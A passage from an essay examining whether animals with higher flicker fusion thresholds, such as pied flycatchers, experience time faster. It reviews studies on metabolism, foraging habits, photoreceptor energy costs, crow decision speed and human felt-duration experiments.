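| Leatherback turtle | 354 kg | 0.00043 | 3 Hz | 15 Hz |

The pied flycatcher was not among the original 34 species, so it is a fairer test of the model. Boström and colleagues used the model to predict thresholds of 95 Hz for pied flycatchers, 96 Hz for collared flycatchers and 97 Hz for blue tits. The measured thresholds averaged 138, 128 and 130 Hz respectively, and the highest for a pied flycatcher was 146 Hz. For the model to predict 138 Hz, a pied flycatcher's metabolic rate would have to be nearly 2,000 times higher.

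The budgerigar is also a small bird with a high metabolic rate, yet the equation overestimates its threshold by 18 Hz. Part of the gap may come from the experiment, which Healy and colleagues rated as less than ideal. Boström and colleagues suggest another reason. Earlier behavioural tests had used birds that live in dim light or eat still or slow-moving food, such as budgerigars, pigeons and chickens, and none had used a bird that chases fast prey through the air.

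### Autrum's hypothesis

This explanation is an example of the zoologist Hansjochem Autrum's hypothesis, from the 1950s, that the speed of an animal's eyes evolves to suit its way of life. On this view, body size matters because a heavy animal turns and stops too slowly to make much use of very recent visual information. A small animal that sits still would also have little use for fast eyes.

The hypothesis predicts that close relatives with different habits will have different thresholds. Haarlem's table includes six species of bull ant, all 12 to 21 mm long and tested in the same study. The three species that are active in bright light have thresholds of 152, 163 and 189 Hz, while the three that are active in dim light have thresholds of 73, 85 and 125 Hz. Although the bright-light ants walk, all three have higher thresholds than any of the flycatchers.

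Predators differ in a similar way. In one comparison described by Lafitte and colleagues, the peregrine falcon, which hunts birds, had higher temporal resolution than Harris's hawk, which mostly eats mammals on the ground. In another, bonnethead sharks, which catch fast prey over bright reefs, had higher resolution than blacknose sharks, which may feed in deeper and dimmer water.

A small fly can have slower eyes than a larger one. *Stochastic, Adaptive Sampling of Information by Microvilli in Fly Photoreceptors* compares light-sensitive cells from a fruit fly, a blowfly and a predatory killer fly. The slow-flying fruit fly had the slowest chemical reactions to light, although it is much smaller than the blowfly.

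It is easy to collect cases like these and to explain afterwards why any particular animal needs fast or slow eyes. But some animals have slower eyes than their way of life requires. Tiger beetles run down their prey, but their vision is too slow for the chase, so they have to stop repeatedly to find the prey again. A better test is to sort many species by habit and check whether the groups' flicker thresholds differ.

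### Flight, hunting and light

Haarlem ran such a test on 229 species from 15 classes, including many invertebrates, and sorted them by how they move, how they find food and how much light they live in. "Active" foragers chase moving food, "ambush" foragers wait for food to come to them, and "grazers" move around to find food that stays still or drifts. A butterfly visiting flowers, for example, is a grazer.

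Flicker fusion thresholds averaged 129 Hz in flying species, 61 Hz in species on land and 40 Hz in species in water. Flyers had higher thresholds than land animals in both bright and dim light, so the difference is not simply due to birds and butterflies flying by day. Ambush foragers averaged 32 Hz, active foragers 67 Hz and grazers 77 Hz. The difference between active foragers and grazers was not significant.

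The statistical model in the thesis predicts the logarithm of the threshold, so each factor multiplies the threshold. An active forager in bright light has a predicted threshold of 48 Hz if it swims, 87 Hz if it lives on land and 138 Hz if it flies. Ambush hunting multiplies the threshold by about 0.53 and dim light by about 0.60. The average threshold for flyers is 2.1 times that for land animals, but the predicted ratio is only about 1.6 when light and foraging are held equal.

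The thesis found no significant effect of body length and did not test metabolic rate. Lafitte and colleagues also found no effect of body size, but they found that thresholds averaged 33 Hz in animals from dim light and 66 Hz in animals from bright light. Their test of body size sorted animals into five broad weight groups and left out insects and crustaceans. It also allowed each class its own baseline, so the difference between a typical small bird and a typical large shark could not count as an effect of size. Healy and colleagues' model had no such baselines, which is one possible reason the results disagree.

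All the flyers in Haarlem's thesis are birds or insects, so the advantage of flight could partly come from something else about those two classes. Of the 33 ambush foragers, 11 are anoles, small lizards of a single genus. The thesis allowed for differences between classes but not for closer kinship within them, so the anoles count as 11 separate pieces of evidence that ambush hunters have slow eyes. The anoles' thresholds also vary widely, from 26 to 70 Hz, even though all 11 species live in bright light and are between 4 and 7 cm long.

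The share of the variation that habits explain depends heavily on which species the model includes. With 213 species from the seven largest classes, habits and light accounted for 57% of the variation, and class added only 3 percentage points. With the other 16 species included, habits and light accounted for 18% and class for most of the rest. Those 16 come from eight classes with no more than three species each, and some have extreme thresholds. The giant African snail, for example, is the only gastropod, so the model can hardly separate the effect of its class on its very low threshold from the effect of its slow way of life. Movement, foraging and light still had significant effects with all the species included.

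In February 2026, Haarlem, Healy and colleagues published a study of 237 species in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world” more quickly than others* (2026), flying species had thresholds about twice those of other animals, and animals that live in bright light generally had faster vision than those that live in darkness or deep water. Among aquatic species, smaller and more manoeuvrable ones tended to see faster. Pursuit predators had significantly higher thresholds than animals that eat still or slow-moving food. The thesis had found no difference between active foragers and grazers, perhaps because it grouped long chases with short bursts.

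Healy, also a co-author of the 2026 study, says in the University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* that deep-sea isopods, relatives of woodlice, can see only a couple of frames per second. The study measured flicker thresholds, not experienced time, although the announcements from both universities state that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds".

### The cost of fast eyes

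Fast vision takes energy, which may be why not every animal has it. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) measured this energy use in two species of fruit fly and in the larger blowfly and fleshfly. They put a fine electrode into single light-sensitive cells in the intact retina and showed each cell the same randomly flickering light many times. They treated the part of the response that repeated every time as signal and the rest as noise.

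From these recordings they calculated how much information each cell passed on per second, using Claude Shannon's formula:

information rate = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df

Here S(f) is the signal power at frequency f and N(f) is the noise power. A cell carries more information if its signal stands out from the noise over a wide range of frequencies. In bright light, cells from the common fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits per second, and cells from the fleshfly carried about 1,130. Almost half of the fleshfly's information came from flicker between 100 and 300 Hz, where the fruit fly's cells carried very little.

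The researchers also estimated how much energy the cells used. A cell's membrane stores electric charge, and the voltage across it changes faster when more channels are open to let charged particles through, but the cell then has to use energy to pump those particles back. In bright light, the cells that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as those that used the least, and conveyed roughly five times as much information. The faster cells therefore used four to five times as much energy per bit.

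Much of this energy is used even when the eye is idle. In complete darkness, the blowfly and fleshfly cells used about 20 times as much energy as those of *Drosophila melanogaster*. An animal with faster eyes than it needs is therefore always wasting energy, so natural selection should favor slower ones. This supports Autrum's hypothesis. It also gives a reason to expect some link between eye speed and metabolism, because an animal that takes in more energy can more easily supply fast eyes. But the link depends on how much energy the eye receives, and the metabolic rate of the whole body is only a rough guide to that.

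Fast vision can also reduce sharpness. An eye can make up for a shorter exposure by pooling light over a larger patch of the retina, but it then loses fine detail. Boström and colleagues expect tits and flycatchers to have given up some sharpness for speed. Eagles, which look for distant prey in open, bright country, have the sharpest vision known.

### Heated eyes

Some animals speed up their eyes by warming them. Swordfish dive from warm surface water into cold water, and the temperature around them may drop by 20 °C or more within minutes. One of the muscles around the eye works as a heater, and a network of blood vessels helps keep the heat in. According to *Fisheries conservation on the high seas*, this system can keep the eyes and brain 10 to 15 °C warmer than the water. The heated eye has about ten times the temporal resolution of an unheated one, which helps the fish follow fast prey.

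Warming a swordfish's eyes does not change its weight, so body size cannot explain the difference in flicker threshold. The heater uses energy, but it warms the eyes and brain without warming the whole fish. Tunas and some sharks also keep their eyes and brains warm, and blowflies heat tissue in their heads.

How fast an eye responds to light can even change with what the animal is doing. *Walking bumblebees see faster* reports that the bees' flight muscles produced heat as they walked, which warmed their eyes and sped up the eyes' electrical response to light. A single flicker threshold for bumblebees therefore doesn't show whether the bee was still or moving during the test.

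Healy and colleagues corrected metabolic rates for temperature but used the flicker thresholds as published, so some of the differences between cold-blooded species in their data may come from how warm the animals were when tested.

### How far the rule holds

Small animals with high metabolic rates tend to see faster, but the tendency is weak once light and way of life are taken into account. The effect of size is less certain than that of metabolic rate. It was significant among the 34 vertebrates, largely because of three turtles. It did not appear in Lafitte and colleagues' review or in Haarlem's thesis, and in the 2026 study it appeared in water. The effect of metabolic rate has a plausible cause, since fast cells need more energy. However, the estimated 13 Hz rise in flicker threshold for a tenfold increase in metabolic rate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 21 Hz, and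 part of it may come from warm eyes.

Predicting flicker thresholds from body size and metabolic rate alone can put species in the wrong order. A brown rat is nearly 300 times lighter than a person and has almost six times the metabolic rate per gram, but its threshold is 39 Hz, compared with the usual 60 Hz for humans. A 45 kg yellowfin tuna reaches 80 Hz, while a 55 g tokay gecko reaches only 20 Hz. The rat and the gecko are nocturnal, and the tuna hunts in bright water.

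Finding the threshold of a particular species therefore requires measuring it. Even for the 34 species the equation is based on, predictions typically miss by about 13 Hz, and the prediction for the pied flycatcher was 43 Hz below the average of the birds tested. The predicted 95 Hz is about 1.6 times the human figure of 60 Hz, while the fastest flycatcher Boström and colleagues tested reached 2.4 times that figure.

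## Whether fast vision shows a fast conscious mind

According to premise 3, a flycatcher's fast vision is a sign that its conscious mind runs fast. This follows only if the fine timing in the bird's eye reaches its experience and the rest of its mind is as fast as its vision.

### Flicker that the brain follows but people do not see

The human brain responds to much flicker that people never notice. Some of the clearest demonstrations use colour. When a red light and an equally bright green light alternate slowly, people see the colour change, but when they alternate 25 times a second or more, people see a steady mixture. The colours merge at a much lower rate than the flashes of a white lamp because human vision follows changes of colour more slowly than changes of brightness.

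Gur and Snodderly (1997), in *A dissociation between brain activity and perception*, recorded from awake monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many colour-sensitive cells there kept firing in time with the alternation between two colours, even at rates where a viewer sees only a single merged colour.

Jiang, Zhou and He (2007), in *Human visual cortex responds to invisible chromatic flicker*, scanned people's brains as they viewed colour flicker too fast to see and a steady colour that looked the same. Activity differed between the two in many visual areas, though not in an area called VO, which responds strongly to colour. They concluded that the cortex itself filters out some of the fast timing, and that cortical activity can differ considerably without changing what a person experiences.

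V1 also follows flicker that people do not see. Older television and computer screens redrew the picture many times a second, so every point on the screen flashed. Williams, Mechler and colleagues reported in *Entrainment to video displays in primary visual cortex of macaque and humans* (2004) that V1 responded in step with these flashes, although viewers saw a steady picture.

Flicker that people cannot see can still influence what they do. In *Alerting and orienting of attention without visual awareness*, Lu, Cai and colleagues (2012) found that colour flicker above the fusion rate made people more alert and drew their attention to its location.

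All these experiments depend on people's reports that a light looks steady, and some viewers may have seen a faint flicker without mentioning it. But that would be an unlikely explanation for the brain scans, in which the whole visual system up to VO responded differently to the two displays even though viewers could not tell them apart.

An ERG records the eye's response to flicker, before the cortex filters any of it out. If some species filter out more than others, ERGs could rank two species in the wrong order for the fastest flicker they can see. Recordings from an animal's visual cortex would not settle what it sees either, because V1 in monkeys follows flicker that is too fast for people to see consciously.

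### What a trained choice adds

The flycatchers' thresholds come from trained choices, so the timing of the flicker must have reached whatever part of the brain decides which lamp to fly to. One natural interpretation is that the bird saw one lamp flicker and picked it. Schukraft answered no when a reader asked, in an online discussion of the Rethink Priorities report, *Doesn’t using behavioural studies based on trained behaviour avoid this concern?*

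An animal's choice shows that it can tell two things apart, but people can sometimes do that without awareness. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance where a light appeared there, which psychologists call blindsight. A patient can explain that it was only a guess, but a flycatcher can't, so researchers would count its correct guess as seeing the flicker.

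But blindsight is unusual, and healthy people who reliably pick out a flickering lamp nearly always say they see it flicker. If birds are conscious at all, the simplest reading of the flycatcher experiment is that they see the flicker too. Schukraft accepts this. The reply in the discussion was that differences in what animals perceive arise easily, since they appear and disappear as the lighting changes.

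Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a fly in a room where someone dims the lights. You can no longer follow the fly as precisely, but the pitch of its buzzing stays the same.

Human vision also has a limit much lower than the CFF. Below about 10 Hz, people can follow a light through its bright and dark phases and tell whether two lights flash together or in turn. Between about 10 and 60 Hz, they still see the lights flicker but can no longer tell whether they flash together. At 50 Hz, flicker is more like a visual texture than a series of events, much as people can see that a surface is rough without seeing each grain.

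A person with a threshold of 60 Hz does not experience 60 separate flashes a second. The rate at which people can follow individual flashes is closer to von Baer's guess of six to ten moments per second. Flicker becomes invisible to the flycatcher at 146 Hz, but we don't know how many flashes it could follow one by one. It might be 24 a second, if this rate rises in proportion to the threshold, or 10, as in people. An experimenter could find out by training birds to choose between a pair of lamps that flash together and a pair that flash in turn.

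Brain recordings could also help if they separate what an animal perceives from what its eyes take in. Andreas Nieder and colleagues did this with crows in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). The crows had to report whether a stimulus, sometimes very faint, had appeared. Early activity in the birds' endbrain mainly followed the strength of the stimulus, while later activity predicted what the bird would report. Some of the late-responding cells were active even when the bird reported a stimulus that was not there.

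The researchers take the later activity as a marker of conscious perception. Sceptics can object that it might reflect a decision about what to report, but the method does distinguish activity that depends on the lamp from activity that depends on the bird's judgement. If someone repeated the experiment with flicker, and the later activity differed between 140 Hz flicker and steady light, that would be better evidence than any ERG that the crow's experience shares the fast timing of its vision.

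### Speed without awareness

Animals do many fast things that may require no awareness at all. Flies are a good example because their chases look so skilful. Land and Collett (1974), in *Chasing behaviour of houseflies (Fannia canicularis)*, filmed male flies pursuing other flies and worked out how the pursuer steers. Much of its turning follows a simple rule:

turning speed now ≈ k × (angle to the target about 30 ms ago)

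Here k is a constant, and the angle is between the pursuer's heading and the direction to the target. The pursuer flies straight if the target is straight ahead. Otherwise it turns toward the target, and it turns faster when the angle is larger.

Fast eyes help a fly follow this rule. A target crossing the fly's view at 500 degrees per second moves 15 degrees during a 30 ms delay, so the fly is always steering towards where the target used to be. Slower eyes would add to the delay and blur the target's image. Natural selection could therefore favour very fast vision in flies even if they had no experience.

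Rethink Priorities also notes that simple, apparently hard-wired rules determine when a fly starts a chase, and that the corrections that keep a hovering hummingbird steady are probably unconscious. People have fast reflexes too. When you touch a hot stove, your spinal cord makes your hand pull back before you feel the pain.

If a fly's fast vision would be equally useful without fast experiences, it is not evidence that the fly has them. The fly may still have experiences while it chases, and they may be fast. But the case for a link between fast vision and fast experience has to rest on animals whose fast vision would be wasted unless their conscious experience were also fast.

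### The evolutionary argument

Jura starts from the fact that each species' flicker threshold fits the way it lives. This suggests that evolution has tuned visual percepts to last long enough to be useful but fade in time for the next one. On this view, it would be odd if evolution had tuned only vision, so other contents of consciousness should also last for as long as suits the animal, "in accord with the visual system's CFF".

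Schukraft gives the idea only about a 40% chance of being right, even under ideal conditions, but explains the reasoning about energy use. Fast vision is worth the energy it uses only if events that matter to the animal happen quickly and the animal can respond usefully. An animal that sees a hawk's approach in fine detail but can't use the detail in time has wasted that energy. So every step between the eye and the muscles has to keep up with the eye, and so does consciousness if the useful response requires a conscious decision.

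The last step is the weak one, because a reflex can also connect the eye to the muscles. A reflex is faster than a decision and probably uses less energy. A species under pressure to react quickly might therefore evolve more reflexes instead of a faster conscious mind.

Schukraft answers that reflexes are enough for some animals but not for others. He compares golden-mantled ground squirrels with tsetse flies, which both have excellent temporal resolution. A ground squirrel that spots a predator must work out whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow, and whether to give an alarm call. It also has different calls for different kinds of predators and locations. More time to think would be valuable to it. The tsetse fly's behaviour is probably much more rigid, so extra thinking time would do little for it, and its fast vision may serve only reflexes.

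On this account, a flicker threshold is evidence about experience only in animals that behave flexibly, depend on vision and live in bright light. This would exclude many of the species with the highest thresholds, because most of them are insects. But it is disputed how flexibly insects behave, and the butterflies and bull ants with some of the highest thresholds may behave more flexibly than tsetse flies.

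Squirrel thresholds also weaken the argument somewhat. American red squirrels have to watch for predators by day, as ground squirrels do, yet their threshold is only half the ground squirrel's 120 Hz. If thinking time explained the ground squirrel's threshold, we would expect red squirrels to need a similar one. Perhaps open ground demands faster vision than forest, but that would explain the difference by what the animals have to see, not by how fast they think.

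The argument also conflates latency with resolution. A ground squirrel needs a short latency to decide before the hawk arrives. Latency and resolution often improve together because quick receptors help with both, but an animal could decide faster without resolving finer detail in time, for instance by weighing fewer options.

Jura's reasoning also gives us reason to doubt that animals with faster vision have faster feelings. Jura expects each kind of conscious content to last in proportion to the interval between the events it concerns. For a flycatcher's vision, those events are the twists of an insect in flight, a few hundredths of a second apart, while for hunger or a sore wing they are hours or days apart. Taken at face value, the principle implies that each kind of experience has its own timescale, and that pain in a flycatcher might last as long as pain in a much slower bird of the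 same size. Applying flicker thresholds to welfare requires feelings to speed up with vision, because welfare depends on feelings.

More generally, we have reason to expect the parts of a mind to speed up together, because extra visual detail would be of little use to someone who could not take it in. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, suggests that when people feel time slow down in an accident, their vision gains resolution because all their neural processing speeds up, including attention. But his idea is about changes within one person, and species could differ in the speed of their eyes for many other reasons, including eye temperature.

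### Whether the other senses keep pace

If an animal's fast vision is a sign of a fast mind, its hearing and touch should be fast too. Some evidence suggests that people's senses share a common pace. Researchers measure this pace with two stimuli, such as two clicks or two flashes, separated by a short gap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* distinguishes the fusion threshold, the shortest gap at which a person notices that the stimuli were not simultaneous, from the order threshold, the shortest gap at which the person can tell which came first.

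Hirsh and Sherrick showed in 1961 that order thresholds are about the same, roughly 20 ms, for sounds, lights and touches. Later reviews that Rethink Priorities cites, by Fink and colleagues in 2006 and Marc Wittmann in 2016, also report similar values across the senses. This would make sense if a single process in the brain put events in order, whichever sense they came through. (People can order two lines of light only 3 ms apart, but in that case the lines are side by side and create an impression of movement, which gives the order away.)

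Fusion thresholds differ much more between the senses. People can hear a gap of two or three milliseconds in a hiss, but a light that goes dark for that long usually looks steady. Smell is slower still. According to *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization*, people can tell odours apart by their timing with a precision of about 120 ms, which is surprisingly good for smell but many times coarser than hearing.

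CFF is a fusion threshold, and fusion thresholds differ between the senses. Order thresholds are similar across the senses, which suggests that people have something like a central pace, but a flicker test does not measure it. If hearing set the rate of experience, the rate for people would be several hundred hertz, and if smell set it, about eight hertz. Inferring the rate of experience from CFF therefore requires a reason to choose vision over the other senses.

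Premise 3 requires that species with faster vision also have faster hearing, touch and thought. The experiments don't test this, because they compare the senses within one species. Schukraft knew of no large study that had tested it, and could offer only a few examples. Songbirds have excellent resolution in both sight and hearing. Insects seem to be fast in both sight and smell, and crustaceans slow in both.

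The example of birds is more complicated when hearing and vision are compared. In *Auditory temporal resolution in birds* (2002), Dooling, Leek and colleagues trained zebra finches, canaries and budgerigars to tell apart sounds that differed only in the fine timing within each repetition. The birds could do this when the whole pattern repeated about once a millisecond, while people needed repetitions of about three or four milliseconds. All three species therefore outperformed people by a factor of roughly three, but the budgerigar's flicker threshold is 75 Hz, only a quarter above the usual human figure. Estimates of how fast a budgerigar experiences time would therefore be quite different depending on whether they were based on its hearing or its vision.

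Insects and crustaceans make a better case for a shared internal pace, because crustaceans are slower in both vision and smell. But odours spread and mix differently in air and in water, and many of the crustaceans in the flicker data live in dim water. Their vision and smell may both be slow simply because the signals they detect are slow, even if the animal has no internal pace common to both senses.

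Flicker thresholds are also harder to interpret in animals that depend little on vision. A bat closing in on a moth makes well over a hundred calls a second and steers by the echoes in the dark, so its eyes could be slow even if its experience were fast. Rats explore with their whiskers and guinea pigs rely heavily on smell, so Rethink Priorities warns against inferring anything about their experience from their low flicker thresholds. The same caution applies to nocturnal and deep-sea animals, since faster experience would presumably help a nocturnal hunter as much as a daytime one.

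This warning weakens the argument considerably, because whether a species lives in bright or dim light accounts for about half of the variation in flicker fusion thresholds among Healy and colleagues' 34 vertebrates. If that half doesn't reflect differences in experience, most of the striking contrasts between species no longer count as evidence, and the comparison has to rely on the smaller differences among animals that live in daylight.

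In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in June 2026, Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth proposed giving up the search for a single pace of experience and set out a framework for comparing what they call "timescapes". *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026), an announcement from Birch's university, LSE, describes a timescape as the characteristic way a species organises, combines and revises what it perceives over time.

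According to The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time*, the researchers want to compare species on five features:

- synchronisation, or how signals combine into a single moment
- revision, or how new input changes what the animal has already perceived
- attention, or how long focus stays on one thing
- persistence, or how long a percept outlasts its cause
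- stability, or how long perception takes to switch from one state to another

A species may be fast on one of these features and slow on another, in which case its experience would have no single speed. The researchers propose to measure the features partly through illusions. For example, when two nearby lights flash one after the other with a suitable delay, people see one light jump across. An experimenter can vary the delay to find when an animal reacts as if it had seen movement. Unlike a flicker test, such illusions show how the animal's brain has combined the events.

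The Debrief gives a range of about 100 to 450 ms for these illusions in people. One cycle of a light at 60 Hz lasts 17 ms, so the human brain seems to assemble its percepts over periods 6 to 27 times as long as the briefest flicker people can see. The Debrief also reports the criticism that flicker thresholds measure only the sensitivity of the retina. That is true of thresholds measured with ERGs, but thresholds measured through trained choices also depend on the brain. The more serious objection is that even the brain's limit for detecting flicker may have little to do with how it builds a percept.

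### How quickly crows decide

A faster mind should also reach decisions sooner. In October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen published an experiment in *Science* in which two carrion crows judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The crows pecked their answer in 235 ms on average, about half the time that people and monkeys take.

Psychologists have used the moving-dots task for decades because they can make it as hard as they like by changing the share of dots that move together while the rest move at random. In this experiment the shares were 3, 9, 27 and 81%, according to Petrova (2026), in *Вороны приняли решение быстрее людей и макак*. On some trials all the dots moved at random, so there was no right answer. The bird could take its time before pecking a target on the side the dots seemed to be heading for, and it got a mealworm if it was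 right. Each crow had more than 100 training sessions before the measurements began, according to Cockerill (2026), in *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test*.

The crows chose correctly on 75% of trials overall and on 99% when most of the dots moved together. Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026) reports that when only 3% of the dots moved together, they were right 56 to 57% of the time, which is still better than guessing.

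The figures for people and monkeys come from other laboratories. Petrova gives averages of 410 to 600 ms for monkeys and 450 to 820 ms for people who work at their own pace. The crows were therefore 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as monkeys and 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as people.

#### Sensing, deciding or moving

The time from the first movement of the dots to the peck includes seeing the dots, deciding and moving the beak. Researchers can roughly separate these stages using recordings from 248 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that functions in birds much like the prefrontal cortex does in people. According to Petrova, the neurons' activity began to differ with the bird's upcoming choice 70 ms after the dots appeared. The activity then grew, and about 50 ms before the peck it reached roughly the same level whether the bird was answering quickly or slowly.

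Thus, in an average trial, the choice signal began after about 70 ms and built up for 115 ms, and the peck took another 50 ms to finish. In 2002, Roitman and Shadlen made similar recordings from monkeys, in a part of the cortex that helps control eye movements. There the signal began to build up about 200 ms after the dots started to move and peaked less than 100 ms before the monkey moved its eyes to answer.

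| Stage | Crows | Monkeys (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice signal begins | 70 ms | 200 ms |
| While the signal builds up | 115 ms | 140 to 330 ms |
| From there to the response | 50 ms | 70 ms |
| Whole response | 235 ms | 410 to 600 ms |

The monkey column combines results from different experiments, so it is only a rough guide. Crows appear to be about 130 ms faster than monkeys before the choice signal begins and 25 to 215 ms faster while it builds up. Faster movement explains little of the difference. *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making* (Schmidbauer, 2026), a conference summary of the work, likewise interprets the short reaction times as a sign of both rapid sensing and rapid decisions.

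#### Faster thinking or less of it

Crows may decide sooner because they process the dots faster or because they settle for less evidence. People and monkeys take longer when the dots are harder to read, because the evidence builds up more slowly, but the crows hardly slowed down. Even when all the dots moved at random, they answered after 254 ms, only 19 ms later than their overall average. They seem to look briefly and then peck, however unclear the motion is.

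The crows seem to have given up some accuracy for speed. If the four levels of difficulty were equally common, their overall score of 75% means that they averaged about 72% when 9 or 27% of the dots moved together, and at most about 88% at the easier of these two levels. Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys were right more than 90% of the time at a similar level of difficulty, though the displays were not identical, which may explain part of the difference. Cockerill writes that the crows' speed did not reduce their accuracy, and Daily Baltic adds that they were just as accurate when they answered quickly, but this compares the crows only with themselves.

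Animals differ in how they trade accuracy for speed. When researchers gave people, rats and mice the same evidence-gathering task, the people put accuracy first, while the rodents behaved as if they were short of time. A crow that earns a mealworm for every correct peck may simply do better by pecking often. To test this, one could reward people for speed until their accuracy matched the crows' and see how much of the speed gap remained.

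Some of it would probably remain, because impatience cannot explain why the choice signal starts so early. Schmidbauer and Nieder suggest several causes, including fast vision, the demands of flight, and the tight packing of neurons in a crow's brain, which shortens the distance signals travel.

The study did not test whether flicker thresholds predict the speed of decisions, and two crows would have been too few to show it. The monkey results are weak evidence that they may not. A rhesus macaque's flicker threshold can reach 95 Hz, about 1.6 times the usual human figure, but the fastest average time for monkeys is only about 10% shorter than the fastest for humans. The slowest average times differ by just over a third.

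#### From quick decisions to quick experience

Much of the process of deciding may also happen outside awareness. The review *Decoding time from space* describes experiments by Kang and colleagues in which people watched the same moving dots while a clock pointer rotated on the screen. Afterwards they reported where the pointer had been when they became aware of their decision. The reported times fitted a model in which the brain gathers evidence unconsciously and the person becomes aware of having decided when the evidence reaches a threshold.

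If crows work the same way, most of the 235 ms would be preparation that the bird does not experience. The peck might even come before full awareness. In Nieder's earlier experiment, the activity the researchers took as a marker of conscious perception was strongest after the stimulus had gone. But the birds in that experiment had to wait before they answered, so the timing may be different when a crow can peck at once.

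The crow study is still the best evidence that a bird's quick vision goes with quick processing further inside the brain. It concerns a brain region involved in flexible, learned behaviour, well beyond the eye and the kind of reflex that steers a fly. But it measures latency, the time a decision takes to arrive. If a crow's decisions come sooner because its signals travel a shorter distance, its experience need not run any faster, just as someone who lives close to work gets there sooner without walking faster.

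## Whether visual resolution and felt duration change together in people

Experiments on people are the nearest thing to a direct test of the argument from flicker, because people, unlike crows, can report how long an interval felt. If finer temporal resolution lengthens experienced time, people should be able to see faster changes when time seems to slow down. Researchers have made time seem longer by dropping people from a tower, surprising them with a photograph or asking them to get ready to move, and have tested whether they could also see faster changes.

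### Reading digits in free fall

People who survive a car crash or a bad fall often say that it happened in slow motion. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether people really see more per second at such moments. They took volunteers to an amusement park in Dallas, where each one rode a platform up a tower and fell backwards 31 m into a net. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds.

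They wore a device on one forearm that showed a two-digit number on two small grids of lights. The display kept switching between the number and its negative, in which the lit points go dark and the dark points light up. The number is easy to read when the display switches slowly, but when it switches fast enough, every point seems to glow equally and the number disappears. A person has to see the two images separately to read the number, so the device tests temporal resolution.

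The test was not strictly a CFF test, because people had to recognise a number rather than just report whether a light flickered. Across 20 people, the shortest readable cycle averaged 47 ms by day and 33 ms at night, or about 21 and 30 Hz. Both rates are well below the usual human CFF of 60 Hz, and someone might still see the display flicker at rates too fast to read the number. The difference between day and night suggests that the result depended on how well the lights stood out.

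During the fall, the cycle was 6 ms shorter than each person's own limit. People's estimates added 36% to the length of their own falls. If their vision had sped up by that much, they should have scored about 79%. They scored far lower, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

The 36% figure comes from only seven people. Each watched someone else fall, then imagined falling and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory, averaging 2.96 seconds. The remembered falls were about 19% longer than the real fall, and the rest of the gap came from the imagined falls being 13% shorter than it. The test of visual resolution was also limited, because each person had just one number to read on a shaking wrist and was required to keep their eyes open for only part of the fall. It would probably have detected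 a large gain in resolution, but could have missed a gain of a few per cent.

Stetson and colleagues argue that the limit probably lies in the brain rather than the eye, because cells carrying signals out of a cat's retina follow flicker up to about 95 or 120 Hz, and many drugs shift people's flicker thresholds. If the eye set the limit, no change in the brain could have made the number readable.

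A harder problem is that people estimated how long their falls lasted only after landing. The researchers suspect that people form richer memories when afraid, which later make the event seem to have lasted longer. If they are right, the fall may not have felt long at the time, and the experiment didn't test whether felt duration and visual resolution change together. If the fall did feel long, time can seem to slow down without a large gain in visual resolution, which is consistent with theories that link the feeling to faster thinking.

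### An unexpected photograph

Surprise can make something seem to last longer, even without fear. In *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) showed six people the same photograph over and over, for half a second each time, with a different one towards the end. All six thought the different photograph stayed on the screen longer, by 12% on average.

If surprise slowed everything down, as in a slow-motion film, sounds would drop in pitch and flashing lights would flash more slowly. To test this, the researchers played a beep with each photograph. A 12% slowdown would have made the odd photograph's beep sound almost two semitones lower. In another version, the photographs flickered at 10 Hz, and the same slowdown would have made the odd one seem to flicker at about 8.9 Hz. Neither effect appeared, and the six people in each test judged the pitch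 or flicker accurately.

The pitch result is weak evidence because the inner ear sorts sounds by frequency, and Pariyadath and Eagleman accept that the result may seem obvious. The flicker test is more relevant, but half a second at 10 Hz contains only five flashes, so a 12% slowdown would have removed about half a flash. People also did not judge duration in these trials, though they often remarked that the odd photograph seemed to last longer. The test measured how fast a visible flicker looked, not the fastest flicker a person can see.

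Surprise may not lengthen felt duration at all. In further experiments, the first item in a series also seemed longer than the rest, but only when people could predict what came next. This happened with repeated pictures and with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but not when the numbers were scrambled. The brain responds less strongly to things it expects, so the researchers suggest that expected pictures seem too short while the odd one seems about right. Frightening pictures, such as spiders and pointed guns, had no more effect than a picture of a coffee cup, which counts against the idea that excitement speeds up an internal clock.

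### Getting ready to reach

Tennis and baseball players sometimes say that the ball slows down just before they hit it. Hagura, Kanai and colleagues (2012, *Ready steady slow*) looked for this effect in five experiments with 56 people in all. Their results favour a link between visual resolution and felt duration.

In the first experiment, 12 people watched a white disc for between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds and judged whether it had stayed for a long or a short time. On some trials they had to touch the screen as soon as the disc changed, and on others they kept still. When they were preparing to reach, the disc could be 85 ms shorter, about 7% of the average display time, and seem to last as long as it did when they kept still.

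In a further experiment, nine people prepared to identify a letter instead of reaching, and the disc did not seem to last longer, so preparing for just any task does not produce the effect. In another, 12 people reached on every trial but knew the target's location in advance on only some. The disc seemed to last 68 ms longer when they knew, which suggests that the effect grows with how fully a person can prepare the movement.

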